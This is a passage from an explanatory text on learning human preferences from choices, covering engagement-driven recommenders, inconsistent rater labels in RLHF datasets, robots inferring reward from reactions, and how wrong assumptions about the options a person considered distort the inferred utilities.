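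To find out why, Epstein and colleagues looked at what participants did over the next 24 hours. Posts that people liked or reposted tended to express their own values, but the values in posts they replied to had almost no correlation with their own (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats), perhaps because people often reply to argue. Published code from 2023 indicates that the platform gave a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. If the platform counts an angry reply as a sign of interest, it will show the user more posts that make her angry, and she may reply to those as well.

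Epstein and colleagues present this loop as a possible explanation that still needs testing. The evidence is thin, because only 149 participants supplied usable engagement records and replies were rare. Even so, the finding points to an assumption behind the logit rule, that we know which option a person picked before we estimate any utilities. The choice is clear when someone selects one of two treatments on a screen, but not when they reply to a post or stare at it for two minutes.

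### Why longer sessions can mean less satisfaction

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that a platform could make users worse off even if it cared only about their welfare. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips and refills the bowl, when the guest may have been hoping someone would take it away.

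Their model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, such as a video, the impulsive self may go straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she is still interested.
- W is the value of what she could do elsewhere in the time an item takes.
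- q is the probability that she is still interested after an item.
- p is the probability that an item pulls her on to the next one, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness".

While she is interested, she gains v − W per item, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Afterwards she gets nothing from the items and loses W on each until the impulse lets go, which takes p/(1 − p) more items on average. The expected totals are

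items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the net value would be negative, the reflective self stays off the platform. The table shows the results for v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.86 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.67 | 7 | 0.5 |
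| Harder still to stop | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

In both of the middle rows, the session grows from five items to seven. The first of these changes makes the user better off, and the second removes most of what she gained from visiting. A platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If it assumes that longer sessions are better and keeps changing its content to make stopping harder, engagement will rise steadily until she suddenly quits.

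Viewing can also rise while net value falls when the user doesn't act on impulse. Suppose p is 0, but the platform replaces one short instructional video with a long series, so that q rises to 0.9 and v falls to 1.2. The user now watches ten items instead of five, and her net value drops from 2.5 to 2.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising the user's welfare if no content is very hard to stop consuming and all of it has roughly equal value. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling. Content with more impulsive appeal can even be better for the user, up to a point, if she also values the harder-to-stop items more.

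Surveys can help a platform find out which situation it is in. If a user says she wants to watch five items and the log records seven, then 1/(1 − q) is 5 and p/(1 − p) is 2, so p is two-thirds. The survey answer supplies the second equation, as a second kind of evidence did for the hospital's two weights. A platform can also check whether changes that increase engagement raise or lower users' reported satisfaction.

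The answers have the same problems as other stated preferences, however. People may name the number of videos they think they ought to watch. A platform that aimed only to reduce the time people regretted could succeed by driving them away, since they would then spend no time there to regret. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones, as did the analyst who decided that a patient's reluctance to exercise shouldn't count. Their model shows what follows from that assumption, but they don't try to prove it.

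Platforms can use both survey answers and engagement to rank content. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop at which experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can make users more likely to return. They also cite an experiment in which showing fewer hostile posts didn't reduce how often people liked and shared. But platforms collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, so most rankings still rely mainly on engagement.

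### Do raters have the preferences they report?

Developers of language models face a version of the same problem when they train on human comparisons, because their own models usually generate both of the answers a rater compares, and the rater may not have wanted either. If developers train a model on those choices and then use it to generate the next pairs, earlier choices also affect which answers raters see later.

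The experiment in which annotators defended answers they had rejected suggested that many of their preferences were weak. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some recorded responses don't reflect any preference, and that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine the responses. They draw on decades of survey research, including the political scientist Philip Converse's finding in the 1960s that many people asked the same political question months apart gave close to random answers.

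They distinguish four types of response. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view but has to say something. A constructed preference is a view the person forms on the spot from whatever stands out. A measurement artifact arises when the task confuses the rater or the rater misreads it. A genuine preference stays fairly stable over time, survives a change of wording, predicts what the person does and fits their related views.

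Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these types in PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries scored answers from language models. They found 44 cases in which someone scored an identical answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and sorted the cases by type.

| Type | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 | Leave out or give less weight |
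| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | 1 | An answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good got 63 and 85 | Use for training |

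The researchers selected these cases because the scores disagreed, so the table leaves out everyone who gave a steady answer, and one in 44 is not the share of all ratings that are genuine. The sorting also relied on judgment, since the first two types differ mainly in whether the content gives anyone a reason to have a view. The table does show why the types need different treatment. A developer loses little by discarding scores for "Hello", but the two scores for the Kanye West answer may each reflect something the rater cares about, such as balance in one and candour in the other.

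### How removing raters changed the harm labels

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful various prompts are. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the ratings the same person gave to prompts with similar meanings. In three pairs that they considered equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in more technical language.

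The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half, so this inconsistency did not cancel out over many raters, as random inconsistency mostly would. Removing the highly inconsistent raters therefore raised the average scores and flipped the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A developer training a model to refuse harmful requests would get noticeably different labels depending on whether it kept those raters.

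This doesn't establish which labels are better. Part of the link between consistency and severity may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing raters also changes whose opinions count. A person who thinks technical wording makes a request more likely to come from an engineer will look inconsistent if the analyst treats technical and non-technical wordings as equivalent. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether removing or down-weighting such raters leads to better reward models.

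The raters in PluriHarms scored prompts rather than choosing between two answers, so the 18.6% can't be applied to the comparisons that most reward models learn from. Comparisons may well be easier. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, but expect preferences to be less stable on questions of value, such as whether an answer is politically neutral.

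One reply to their argument is that existing models allow for noise. If someone chooses answer A in 75% of situations, the Bradley–Terry model can represent this as a mild preference, and a more elaborate model could give each rater a separate level of noise. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often reasonable for constructed preferences. They object that the same 75% could come from the order of the answers on the screen, in which case the reward model would learn an effect of the display rather than a preference. A developer can test for this with little effort by repeating a few pairs with the order reversed.

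Repeating a question won't reveal that raters interpret it differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Each could give the same answers every time, and the learner would treat their disagreement as a difference in values even though they were answering different questions. Someone has to ask the raters what they meant to find this out.

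### What people write when nobody gives them a menu

PRISM also contains this kind of evidence, because it asked participants to describe in a few sentences how an AI system should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 of these answers from people in 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most common request, appearing in 49% of answers, while each other value was requested by fewer than a quarter of people. Participants disagreed about whether a system should seem human and whether it should have strict safety limits.

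People who agreed on truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted sources for every claim, some wanted the opinions of experts, and some wanted the system to include unpopular views. Suppose a developer shows raters one answer that cites official guidance and another that also describes a dissenting theory. Two raters who care about truth could pick different answers, and the software would record only that they disagreed. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale add that such a comparison leaves out the reasons for a preference, its strength, and whether the rater was thinking of her own convenience or of what would be good for everyone.

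Open answers also have weaknesses. The answers averaged 40 words, so they mostly show what came to mind first, and someone who didn't mention privacy may still care about it. The participants were English-speaking online workers. Two people independently coded a sample of the answers and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the 49% for truthfulness is approximate. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also argue that language models' frequent false statements suggest that current methods fail to identify what people want. That doesn't follow, because a developer may know that users want accuracy and be unable to provide it.

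Many participants also distinguished between what a system should do by default and what it should do when asked. A user might want neutral answers about politics in general but a frank opinion when she requests one. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale say comparisons between two answers can't capture this distinction. That seems too strong, because a reward model scores each answer together with its prompt, so it could learn the difference from comparisons that include both kinds of prompt. The developer would have to know that the distinction matters before choosing the prompts, and could find out by reading what people wrote.

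## What goes wrong when the learner assumes the wrong options

When a rater compares two answers, the developer knows the options because both answers were on the screen. But people also react to machines without choosing from a fixed set of options, such as by pushing a robot's arm aside, switching the robot off or telling it what to do. A learner that treats these reactions as choices has to assume what else the person could have done, and if that assumption is wrong, more data can make its estimates worse.

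### Treating every reaction as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed a general method for learning from such reactions. Besides the logit choice rule, the learner needs the set of options the person was choosing from and a grounding function, which translates each option into something the robot might do. The learner is estimating the utility of the robot's behaviour, which AI researchers usually call reward, so it has to translate options that aren't robot behaviour, such as pressing a button or speaking a sentence.

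Suppose a robot is carrying a tray across a room, and its owner presses the off button when she could have left it alone. The grounding function maps pressing the button to a route that ends where the robot stopped, and leaving it alone to the rest of the planned route. If the learner initially thought it equally likely that finishing the route was worth 2 more or 2 less to her than stopping, then with β = 1 the press raises the probability of "2 less" from 50% to 88%.

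The same method applies to language. A robot told not to go into the water could obey by standing still, but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. A learner that considers what else the person could have said will therefore look for a dry route. The learner can also learn from the state of a room. If a carpet beside a paved path has no footprints, people have probably been avoiding it.

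Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner may be wrong about options it never observes. For example, if the robot's owner was out of the room, she couldn't have pressed the button, but a learner that assumes she could will treat her silence as approval of the whole route.

### The peanut shopper in numbers

The shopper described by Freedman and colleagues, who noticed only the peanuts in flashy packaging, shows how such a mistake grows. Suppose the robot considers two descriptions of her equally likely, with these utilities:

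| | Flashy pack | Plain pack |
|---|---|---|
| Likes flashy packaging | 1 | 0 |
| Wants more peanuts for less money | 0 | 2 |

With β = 1, a shopper who sees both packs buys the flashy one 73% of the time if she likes flashy packaging and 12% of the time if she wants more peanuts. If the robot assumes she saw both, one purchase of the flashy pack raises its probability that she likes flashy packaging from 50% to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12), or 86%. A second purchase raises it to 97%, and a third to 99.6%.

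If the robot knew that she had noticed only the flashy pack, its estimate would stay at 50% no matter how often she bought it, as with the patient who never saw treatment B. Random slips tend to average out over many purchases, but here the robot repeats the same mistake with every purchase.

The error also takes time to undo. If she really wants more peanuts and starts buying the plain pack after those three purchases, she must buy it five times before the robot's estimate falls below 50%. If the robot takes over the shopping before then, it will keep buying the flashy pack, and she may never notice the other one.

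### Five kinds of wrong set

In a study presented at a 2020 workshop, Freedman and colleagues simulated learners that assume the wrong set of options. Some wrong sets did far more damage than others, though this is an early result from toy environments. The study left out cases in which the person picks something the learner thought impossible, because the learner can detect those.

They labelled the remaining errors with a letter and a number. The letter is A if the person's best option is in both the considered set and the assumed set, and B if it is only in the assumed set. The number is 1 if the assumed set only leaves out options the person considered, 2 if it only adds options she didn't consider, and 3 if it does both. B1 can't occur, because an assumed set that adds no options can't contain one she didn't consider.

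The researchers used four square grids with lava on some squares. A simulated person picked the best route in her considered set, according to how much she minded lava and how much she gained or lost with each step. The learner knew that reaching the goal was worth 2 points to her and had to estimate the lava and step weights from her route. For each class of error, the researchers drew six random pairs of considered and assumed sets in each grid, for 24 cases per class.

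In each case, the learner made one estimate with the correct set and another with the wrong one, then planned a route from each. Regret is how much worse the second route was than the first, judged by the person's true utilities. It is negative if the wrong set happened to lead to a better route. The researchers also compared the two estimates' entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the learner is certain and highest when it considers every description of the person equally likely.

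| Class | Best option | Assumed set | Usual effect on the learner | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | In both sets | Leaves options out | Overconfident | 0.04 |
| A2 | In both sets | Adds options | Underconfident | −0.04 |
| A3 | In both sets | Does both | Overconfident | −0.001 |
| B2 | Only in the assumed set | Adds options | Underconfident | 0.23 |
| B3 | Only in the assumed set | Does both | Mixed | 2.06 |

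The median regret was zero in every class, so assuming the wrong set often made no difference to the quality of the route. The high average for B3 comes from a few cases with very high regret. One case had a regret of 24.7, half the total for all 24 cases.

Random sets are not realistic, so the researchers also tested a plausible human bias in a fifth grid. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the place to finish. The learner assumed that she had also considered a route that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere. When she picked a long route through some lava, the learner concluded that she minded lava less than she actually did. Adding this single route to the assumed set produced a regret of 0.666, a third of what reaching the goal was worth in the main experiments.

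### When the errors cancel out

The results for A1 and A2 are exact mirror images, and Freedman and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the expected regret is zero. Suppose a patient considers treatments A, B and monitoring (C) and picks A, but the learner assumes she considered only A and B, and this error leads to a recommendation 3 points worse for her than the correct set would have produced. Now swap the sets, so that she considers only A and B while the learner assumes all three. If she still picks A, the two sets lead to the same two estimates as before, but the better one now comes from the wrong set, so the regret is −3 and the two cases average zero.

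The theorem requires that she pick the same option from either set, and that each pair of sets be as likely as the swapped pair. The peanut shopper violates the first condition if she wants more peanuts, because she would usually have bought the plain pack if she had seen it. A hospital may well violate the second, because patients overlook listed treatments more often than they consider unlisted ones. The errors then run mostly in one direction and don't cancel out.

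### How a learner can infer the opposite of the truth

B3 is the worst class because the person's pick can be the worst option in the assumed set. In one simulation, the person considered two bad routes and picked the one with slightly less lava. The assumed set contained that route and several that were shorter and had less lava, so the learner inferred that she wanted a long route through lava.

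The peanut example shows why B2 is usually milder. Suppose the shopper overlooks the plain pack and considers the flashy pack and a gold tin of peanuts, which is flashier and more expensive. The tin is worth 3 to her if she likes flashy packaging and −1 if she wants more peanuts for less money. She buys the flashy pack.

| Assumed set | Probability that she likes flashy packaging |
|---|---|
| Flashy pack and gold tin (correct) | 14% |
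| All three (B2, if she wants more peanuts) | 50% |
| Flashy pack and plain pack (B3, if she wants more peanuts) | 86% |

Turning down the gold tin is good evidence that she doesn't care for flashy packaging. If the learner wrongly includes the plain pack among her options, it counts a second refusal, which is evidence for the opposite, and in this example the two refusals cancel exactly. If it also leaves out the tin, it counts only the false refusal. B2 doesn't protect against this if she noticed just one option, as in the original example, because there is no real refusal to count.

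A hospital could easily make a B3 error. Suppose a surgeon tells a patient about treatment A and an older, harsher operation that isn't in the software, and she picks A because it is milder. If the software assumes she chose between A and the even milder treatment B, it will infer that she is willing to accept burdensome treatment.

### Is it safer to assume too many options or too few?

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set, because that makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. Their evidence for preferring A2 is weak. The average regret in A2 was −0.04, but the standard deviation across the 24 cases was about 0.5, so the true average could easily be zero or slightly positive. A large assumed set also leads to B2 whenever the person has overlooked her best option, and the learner can't tell when that has happened.

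Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend that a robot err toward underestimating the options a person has. They imagine someone using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. She wants to keep the cup upright, but she can't control the arm well enough to avoid spilling three-quarters of the coffee. A robot that assumes she could have made any movement will conclude that she wanted to spill it.

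If a person always picks the best option she has, a learner that assumes too few options can never rule out her true utilities. The option she picked was the best in the full set, so it is also the best in any subset that contains it. At worst, the learner assumes she had only one option and learns nothing from her choice. A learner that assumes she had options she didn't have, however, can become certain of something false.

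This proof also implies that assuming extra options makes a learner overconfident, whereas in the simulations by Freedman and colleagues extra options usually made it underconfident. Part of the reason may be that their learner allowed for imperfect choices. With the gold tin, for example, the right estimate is 50% if the shopper noticed all three products and bought the flashy pack, but a learner that leaves out the tin estimates 86%. Here, assuming too few options causes the overconfidence. This overconfidence can't happen under Jonnavittula and Losey's assumptions, because a shopper who always picked her best option would not have bought the flashy pack under either description.

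They also tested their approach with ten students, who used a joystick to teach a robot arm three tasks that the controls made difficult. A learner that assumed the students could have made any movement copied their mistakes. A learner that compared their movements only with similar or simpler ones came closer to the intended goals. But a third learner, which compared them only with small random variations, also assumed too few options and did worse than the one that included simpler movements. These results support choosing the alternatives carefully more than they support any general rule about how many to include. The gold tin example suggests the same, because including the option the shopper had really turned down helped there.

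Waiting for people to reveal their options is slow. Suppose a user can either tilt a cup or turn it over, and strongly prefers tilting it. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that with β = 5 and utilities 1 apart, the chance that she turns it over at least once in 50 attempts is at most 29%. People rarely demonstrate the options they dislike, but the learner needs to know about those options to interpret people's choices.

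### How small errors differ from missing options

People can also fail to consider options because they don't look far enough ahead. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person in a grid who plans only a few steps ahead and heads for a nearby reward because she can't see a larger one further away. A learner that uses the logit rule and assumes she saw both will infer that the nearby reward is not much smaller than the distant one. In these simulations, wrongly assuming the logit rule hurt the learner's estimates far more than irrationality that the learner knew about.

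Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, later found more encouraging results about errors in the model of people in general. They prove that a tiny error can in theory cause an enormous error in the estimated utilities, but their proof relies on behaviour that departs from the model at exactly the actions the learner saw. Under a smoothness condition, the expected squared error in the weights is at most proportional to the gap between the model and real behaviour. The condition roughly means that if raising a weight has made an action less attractive, raising it further won't make the action attractive again. In simulations and in a spacecraft-landing game with ten human players, the estimates improved steadily as the model of the players improved.

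This guarantee is less reassuring about wrong option sets, because those errors are often large. Hong and colleagues measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match. A shopper who wants more peanuts but sees only the flashy pack buys it with certainty, whereas the learner gives that purchase a probability of 12%. The divergence is ln(1/0.12), about 2.1. If she can pick something to which the learner gives zero probability, the divergence is infinite and the guarantee puts no limit on the error. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data would identify the weights if the model were right, which isn't the case when a hospital offers only A and B.

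The logit rule offers some protection. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports a theoretical result by Skalse and Abate that a learner using the logit rule can tolerate a fairly wide range of errors in its model of people, while one that assumes people choose perfectly can't tolerate any. That range doesn't include the error in the peanut example, where the learner used the logit rule and still became 99.6% certain of something false.

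### An agent that misreads the menu

An AI agent that chooses for someone can also be wrong about the options. In an example from *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026), a user asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation and gets one from a political science journal, because the agent interprets "economics" too broadly. In the paper's model, the agent turns each menu into an interpreted menu, which may omit available options or add unavailable ones, and then picks its favourite from that. Here the learner is the user, who sees only the real menu and the recommendation and tries to infer the agent's preferences from them.

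Suppose an agent that advises patients ranks treatment A above treatment B, and B above monitoring (C), but has mixed up the names, mistaking A for B, B for C, and C for A.

| Menu | Interpreted menu | Recommendation | Available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B | No |
| B | C | C | No |
| C | A | A | No |
| A, B | B, C | B | Yes |
| B, C | A, C | A | No |
| A, C | A, B | A | Yes |
| A, B, C | A, B, C | A | Yes |

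A patient who sees only options A and B will conclude that the agent prefers B to A, when the agent actually prefers A. The recommendation of B doesn't look wrong, because B is available.

Kops and Tsakas work out what the patient could learn from the agent's recommendations for every possible menu. Their weakest condition, monotonicity, is that adding options to the real menu never removes any from the interpreted one. If the agent recommends B from a short menu and A from a longer menu that includes all the same options, it must prefer A to B, because B was still in the interpreted menu when it picked A. But some comparisons may never come up, so the agent's ranking could differ from the patient's even if all its recommendations match what she wants.

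To check the whole ranking, she needs a stronger condition, double monotonicity. It requires that one interpreted menu contain another only if the same is true of the corresponding real menus. The agent's only possible mistake is then to swap options consistently, as in the table. She can identify every swap from the menus with a single option, and the ranking from the remaining menus. She can now tell whether the agent's preferences match hers, but it may still recommend treatments she can't have.

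To rule that out, the agent's interpretation must also be idempotent, meaning that applying it a second time changes nothing. The agent in the table fails this test because A becomes B the first time and C the second. An agent that meets both conditions reads every menu correctly, and its recommendations satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference.

Checking only that every recommendation is available is insufficient, because an agent could pass while ignoring every option on the menu except the one it recommends. Its recommendations would then provide no evidence about its preferences.

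These results are mathematical, and Kops and Tsakas didn't test them on real agents. Language models can give different answers to the same question, while the agent in the theory always gives the same one. The theory also requires recommendations from every menu, including those with only one option. A hospital could test an agent this way by giving it artificial menus before patients use the agent.

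### A third option that changes the winner

Even a learner that knows exactly which options each person saw can reach different conclusions depending on which options the developer included. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows this with five imaginary people ranking three colours by preference. Two rank red first, green second and blue last, and the other three rank blue first, red second and green last.

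If developers ask only about red and blue, blue wins three to two. If they add green and ask everyone about every pair, they get the following results.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Red against blue | Blue wins 3–2 |
| Red against green | Red wins 5–0 |
| Blue against green | Blue wins 3–2 |

Red now has 7 wins, blue has 6 and green has 2. A reward model that gives each colour a single score ranks them by these totals when every pair is equally common in the data, so red comes first. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these results scores red about 0.3 higher than blue, which implies that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when only 40% do. The model can't fit all three results at once, and red's clear victory over green raises red's score.

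Maura-Rivero and colleagues confirmed the reversal by training a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on 2,048 simulated comparisons. When asked for its favourite colour, the model almost always answered blue if the data included only red and blue, but almost always answered red if the data also included green. The alternative training method they recommend produced blue in both cases.

The reversal happens because the learner fits one set of scores to people with different rankings. Unlike the televisions in the decoy experiments, green doesn't change anyone's choice between red and blue. If all five people had the same utilities and followed the logit rule, adding green would not systematically change the gap between red and blue.

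Red may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last and two of the five people rank blue last, although Maura-Rivero and colleagues think a system should follow the majority. But the result depends on which questions the developer asked, which should worry even someone who prefers the compromise. If the data contained more than twice as many comparisons of red with blue as of either colour with green, the Bradley–Terry scores would put blue first again. In the same way, a hospital that pooled its patients' comparisons could change which treatment its tool recommends just by asking more often about a treatment that hardly anyone wants.

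## Methods that take the option set into account

Engineers and economists have developed several ways to learn from choices without knowing exactly what people chose from. Some change the options the learner assumes, some change the formula that connects utilities with choices, and others change the options people are offered. Each method drops the assumption that the learner knows the option set but makes another assumption, which can also be wrong.

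### Assuming that people could do less

Jonnavittula and Losey, who advise robots to assume too few options rather than too many, also propose a way to choose which options to assume. The robot starts with the movements a person made with the joystick. For each one, it adds three kinds of alternative to the assumed set: the same movement with small slips, a similar movement that needs fewer joystick commands, and a similar movement in which the commands change less. It then applies the logit choice rule as usual.

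In the coffee example, the simpler movements spill more coffee than the user's movement did. Compared with them, hers looks like an effort to keep the cup upright, so the robot infers that she wants it upright even though she spilled coffee every time. The method assumes that people demonstrate a task about as well as they can. If an expert tilted the cup on purpose to pour a little away, she might make the same movement, and the robot would wrongly infer that she wanted the cup upright.

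The ten students in the robot-arm study gave three to five demonstrations of each task, and they rated this method as more trustworthy than the two alternatives. But the researchers had designed the tasks so that the students couldn't show what they wanted. In one task, the arm had to rotate around an obstacle to reach a bin, but the joystick could only change the position of the robot's hand. A learner that assumes people can demonstrate any motion is bound to do badly there. The method also has settings that may need adjusting for each environment.

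Assuming that people had fewer options than they did slows learning. Suppose the peanut shopper saw both packs and bought the flashy one three times. The robot should then be almost certain that she likes flashy packaging, but if it assumes she noticed only that pack, it will learn nothing. It also isn't obvious how a hospital would apply the method, because a treatment on a list has no simpler version. The nearest equivalent might be to assume that a patient considered only the treatments her surgeon recorded discussing with her.

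### Allowing for what people overlook

A learner can assign a probability to each set of options the person might have considered, instead of assuming one set. For each possible description of the person, it then calculates how likely her choice would be from each set and averages these probabilities, weighted by how likely each set is.

Suppose the robot knows that the shopper always notices the flashy pack and has a 30% chance of noticing the plain one. If she doesn't notice the plain pack, she buys the flashy one whatever she values. The chance that she buys the flashy pack is therefore

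0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.731 = 0.919 if she likes flashy packaging

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.119 = 0.736 if she wants more peanuts for less money.

One purchase raises the probability that she likes flashy packaging from 50% to 0.919 / (0.919 + 0.736), or 56%. The robot reached 86% because it assumed she saw both packs.

How further purchases change the estimate depends on how her attention works. If she has an independent 30% chance of noticing the plain pack on each trip, three purchases of the flashy pack raise the estimate to 66%. If she either always notices the plain pack or never does, three purchases leave the estimate at 54%, lower than after one. In that case, a long run of flashy packs is mostly evidence that she has never noticed the plain one, so the estimate moves back towards 50%.

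Purchases from a single shelf aren't enough to estimate the 30% chance that a customer notices the plain pack. Suppose that all the shop's customers are alike and that 26% of them buy the plain pack. They may want more peanuts and have a 30% chance of noticing the plain pack, or they may like flashy packaging and have a 98% chance of noticing it. Both explanations predict 26%. Caplin (2016) starts his review of research on attention, *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, from this problem, that ordinary choice data mix up what people want with what they perceive.

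### What a changed pick reveals

An analyst who has someone's choices from several menus can sometimes separate attention from preference without knowing any probabilities. In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) assume only that removing an option the person hasn't noticed doesn't change which other options she notices. They call a considered set that behaves this way an attention filter.

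Suppose a patient picks x from a menu but picks something else when the hospital removes y. If she hadn't noticed y, removing it wouldn't have changed which options she considered, and she would have picked x again. So she must have noticed y, and since she picked x anyway, she prefers x to y.

Take a patient who makes the following picks from treatment A, treatment B and monitoring (C).

| Menu | Pick |
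|---|---|
| A, B, C | A |
| A, B | A |
| B, C | B |
| A, C | C |

Her picks from pairs form a cycle, so no ranking fits them if she noticed every option. She may rank the options C, A, B but overlook C (monitoring) whenever B is on the screen. Or she may rank them A, B, C but overlook A when the screen shows only A and C. Monitoring ranks first in one explanation and last in the other, but both put A above B. The test also puts A above B, because removing B from the full menu changes her pick from A to C.

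The method can even contradict seemingly plain evidence. In an example adapted from Masatlioglu and colleagues, a supermarket's first aisle has room for two products, and a customer never looks in the second aisle. Muesli and cornflakes come in boxes too big to share an aisle, and the shop always puts cornflakes first. She therefore never buys muesli when cornflakes are on sale, and she buys cornflakes when the shop stocks only those two, even though she prefers muesli. When cornflakes, honey, muesli and chocolate are all in stock, she finds cornflakes and honey in the first aisle and buys honey. When the cornflakes sell out, muesli moves forward and she buys muesli. When the honey also sells out, chocolate moves forward and she buys chocolate. The first change shows that she prefers honey to cornflakes and the second that she prefers muesli to honey, so she must prefer muesli to cornflakes.

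The assumption about attention is reasonable for someone who reads only the first page of search results or looks only at the three cheapest suppliers. It fails if removing an overlooked treatment makes the list easier to read and so leads a patient to notice another. The analyst can partly check the assumption, because Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that choices fit their model exactly when the preferences inferred this way never form a cycle.

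The method often doesn't settle the most useful comparison. If someone picks television A from a menu of two but television B when a decoy is added, her switch shows that she noticed the decoy and prefers B to it, but not whether she prefers A or B. The method also needs picks that change in this way, because someone whose picks satisfy the weak axiom on every menu may have weighed every option or noticed only the one she picked.

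### Reporting a range instead of a number

A learner that can't tell which options people noticed can still report every set of preferences that fits the data. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, assume only that everyone considered at least some minimum number of options. They allow the options each person considered to depend in any way on that person's preferences.

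They applied this to 111,890 American households buying car insurance. Each household chose one of five deductibles, from $100 to $1,000. A deductible is the part of a repair bill that the household pays before the insurer pays the rest. The researchers assumed that every household considered at least three of the five options. A household could then have overlooked at most two deductibles that it liked better than its pick, so its pick had to be one of its three favourites.

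They combined this with a model in which households follow expected utility theory and differ in how much they dislike risk. Prices and the chance of a claim varied between households, so the researchers could use the households' choices to rule out many distributions of risk aversion. They kept every distribution that was consistent with the choices under some pattern of attention, then repeated the analysis with two stricter assumptions. The table shows how much a household with average risk aversion would pay, beyond the expected loss of $100, to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000.

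| Assumption about attention | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| At least three deductibles considered, with no other restriction | $62 to $307 |
| All sets of the same size equally likely, whatever the household's risk aversion | $115 to $117 |
| Each deductible has its own chance of being considered, whatever the household's risk aversion | $211 to $216 |

The two stricter models give very precise estimates that don't overlap. Their precision therefore comes largely from their assumptions about attention, which the researchers had no direct way to check. An insurer that ran only one of the models would have no warning of this.

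Models with such restrictions are common because they give definite estimates. *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (2023), for example, lets attention differ between broad types of people but assumes that, within a type, attention is unrelated to individual tastes. That assumption would be wrong for a patient who dreads long treatment and so scrolls quickly past any option that lasts for months.

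Barseghyan and colleagues also found that their model fits only if more than three-quarters of households overlooked at least one deductible. This conclusion depends on their model of utility being right, since some households may have noticed all five deductibles and compared them badly.

For a hospital, the range may be too wide to be useful. Suppose it offers A, B and monitoring, 60% of patients pick A, 25% pick B and 15% pick monitoring, and each patient considered at least two of the options. Patients who picked A don't rank it last, so at most 40% of patients rank A last. But the share who like monitoring best could be anything from 0 to 100%, since patients who picked A or B may have overlooked monitoring, and those who picked monitoring may have overlooked something they like better. If some patients considered only one option and the hospital can't put an upper limit on how many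 did, it can't rule out any distribution of preferences from the picks alone.

### Options that are nearly the same

The logit rule can fail even when people notice every option. In the example of the second manufacturer, it predicts that listing treatment A twice will cut B's share from 27% to 16%. If B instead keeps its 27% and the two versions of A get 36.5% each, a learner using the logit rule will infer that each version of A is worth only 0.3 more than B, instead of 1, even though patients' preferences haven't changed.

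Robots face this problem constantly, because a robot arm can follow endless slightly different paths to the same place. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct for it by dividing each option's term in the logit formula by a measure of how crowded its surroundings are:

P(c from C) ∝ exp(βu(c)) / Σ s(c, c′)

The symbol ∝ means the learner rescales the results to sum to 1. The similarity s(c, c′) can be 1 for identical options and close to 0 for very different ones, and the sum runs over all the options, including c itself. With two identical versions of A, the sum is 2 for each version and 1 for B. Each version's term falls from 2.718 to 1.359, so their combined probability is 73% and B's stays at 27%. If the two versions have a similarity of 0.5, the sum for each is 1.5 and B's probability falls to 22%.

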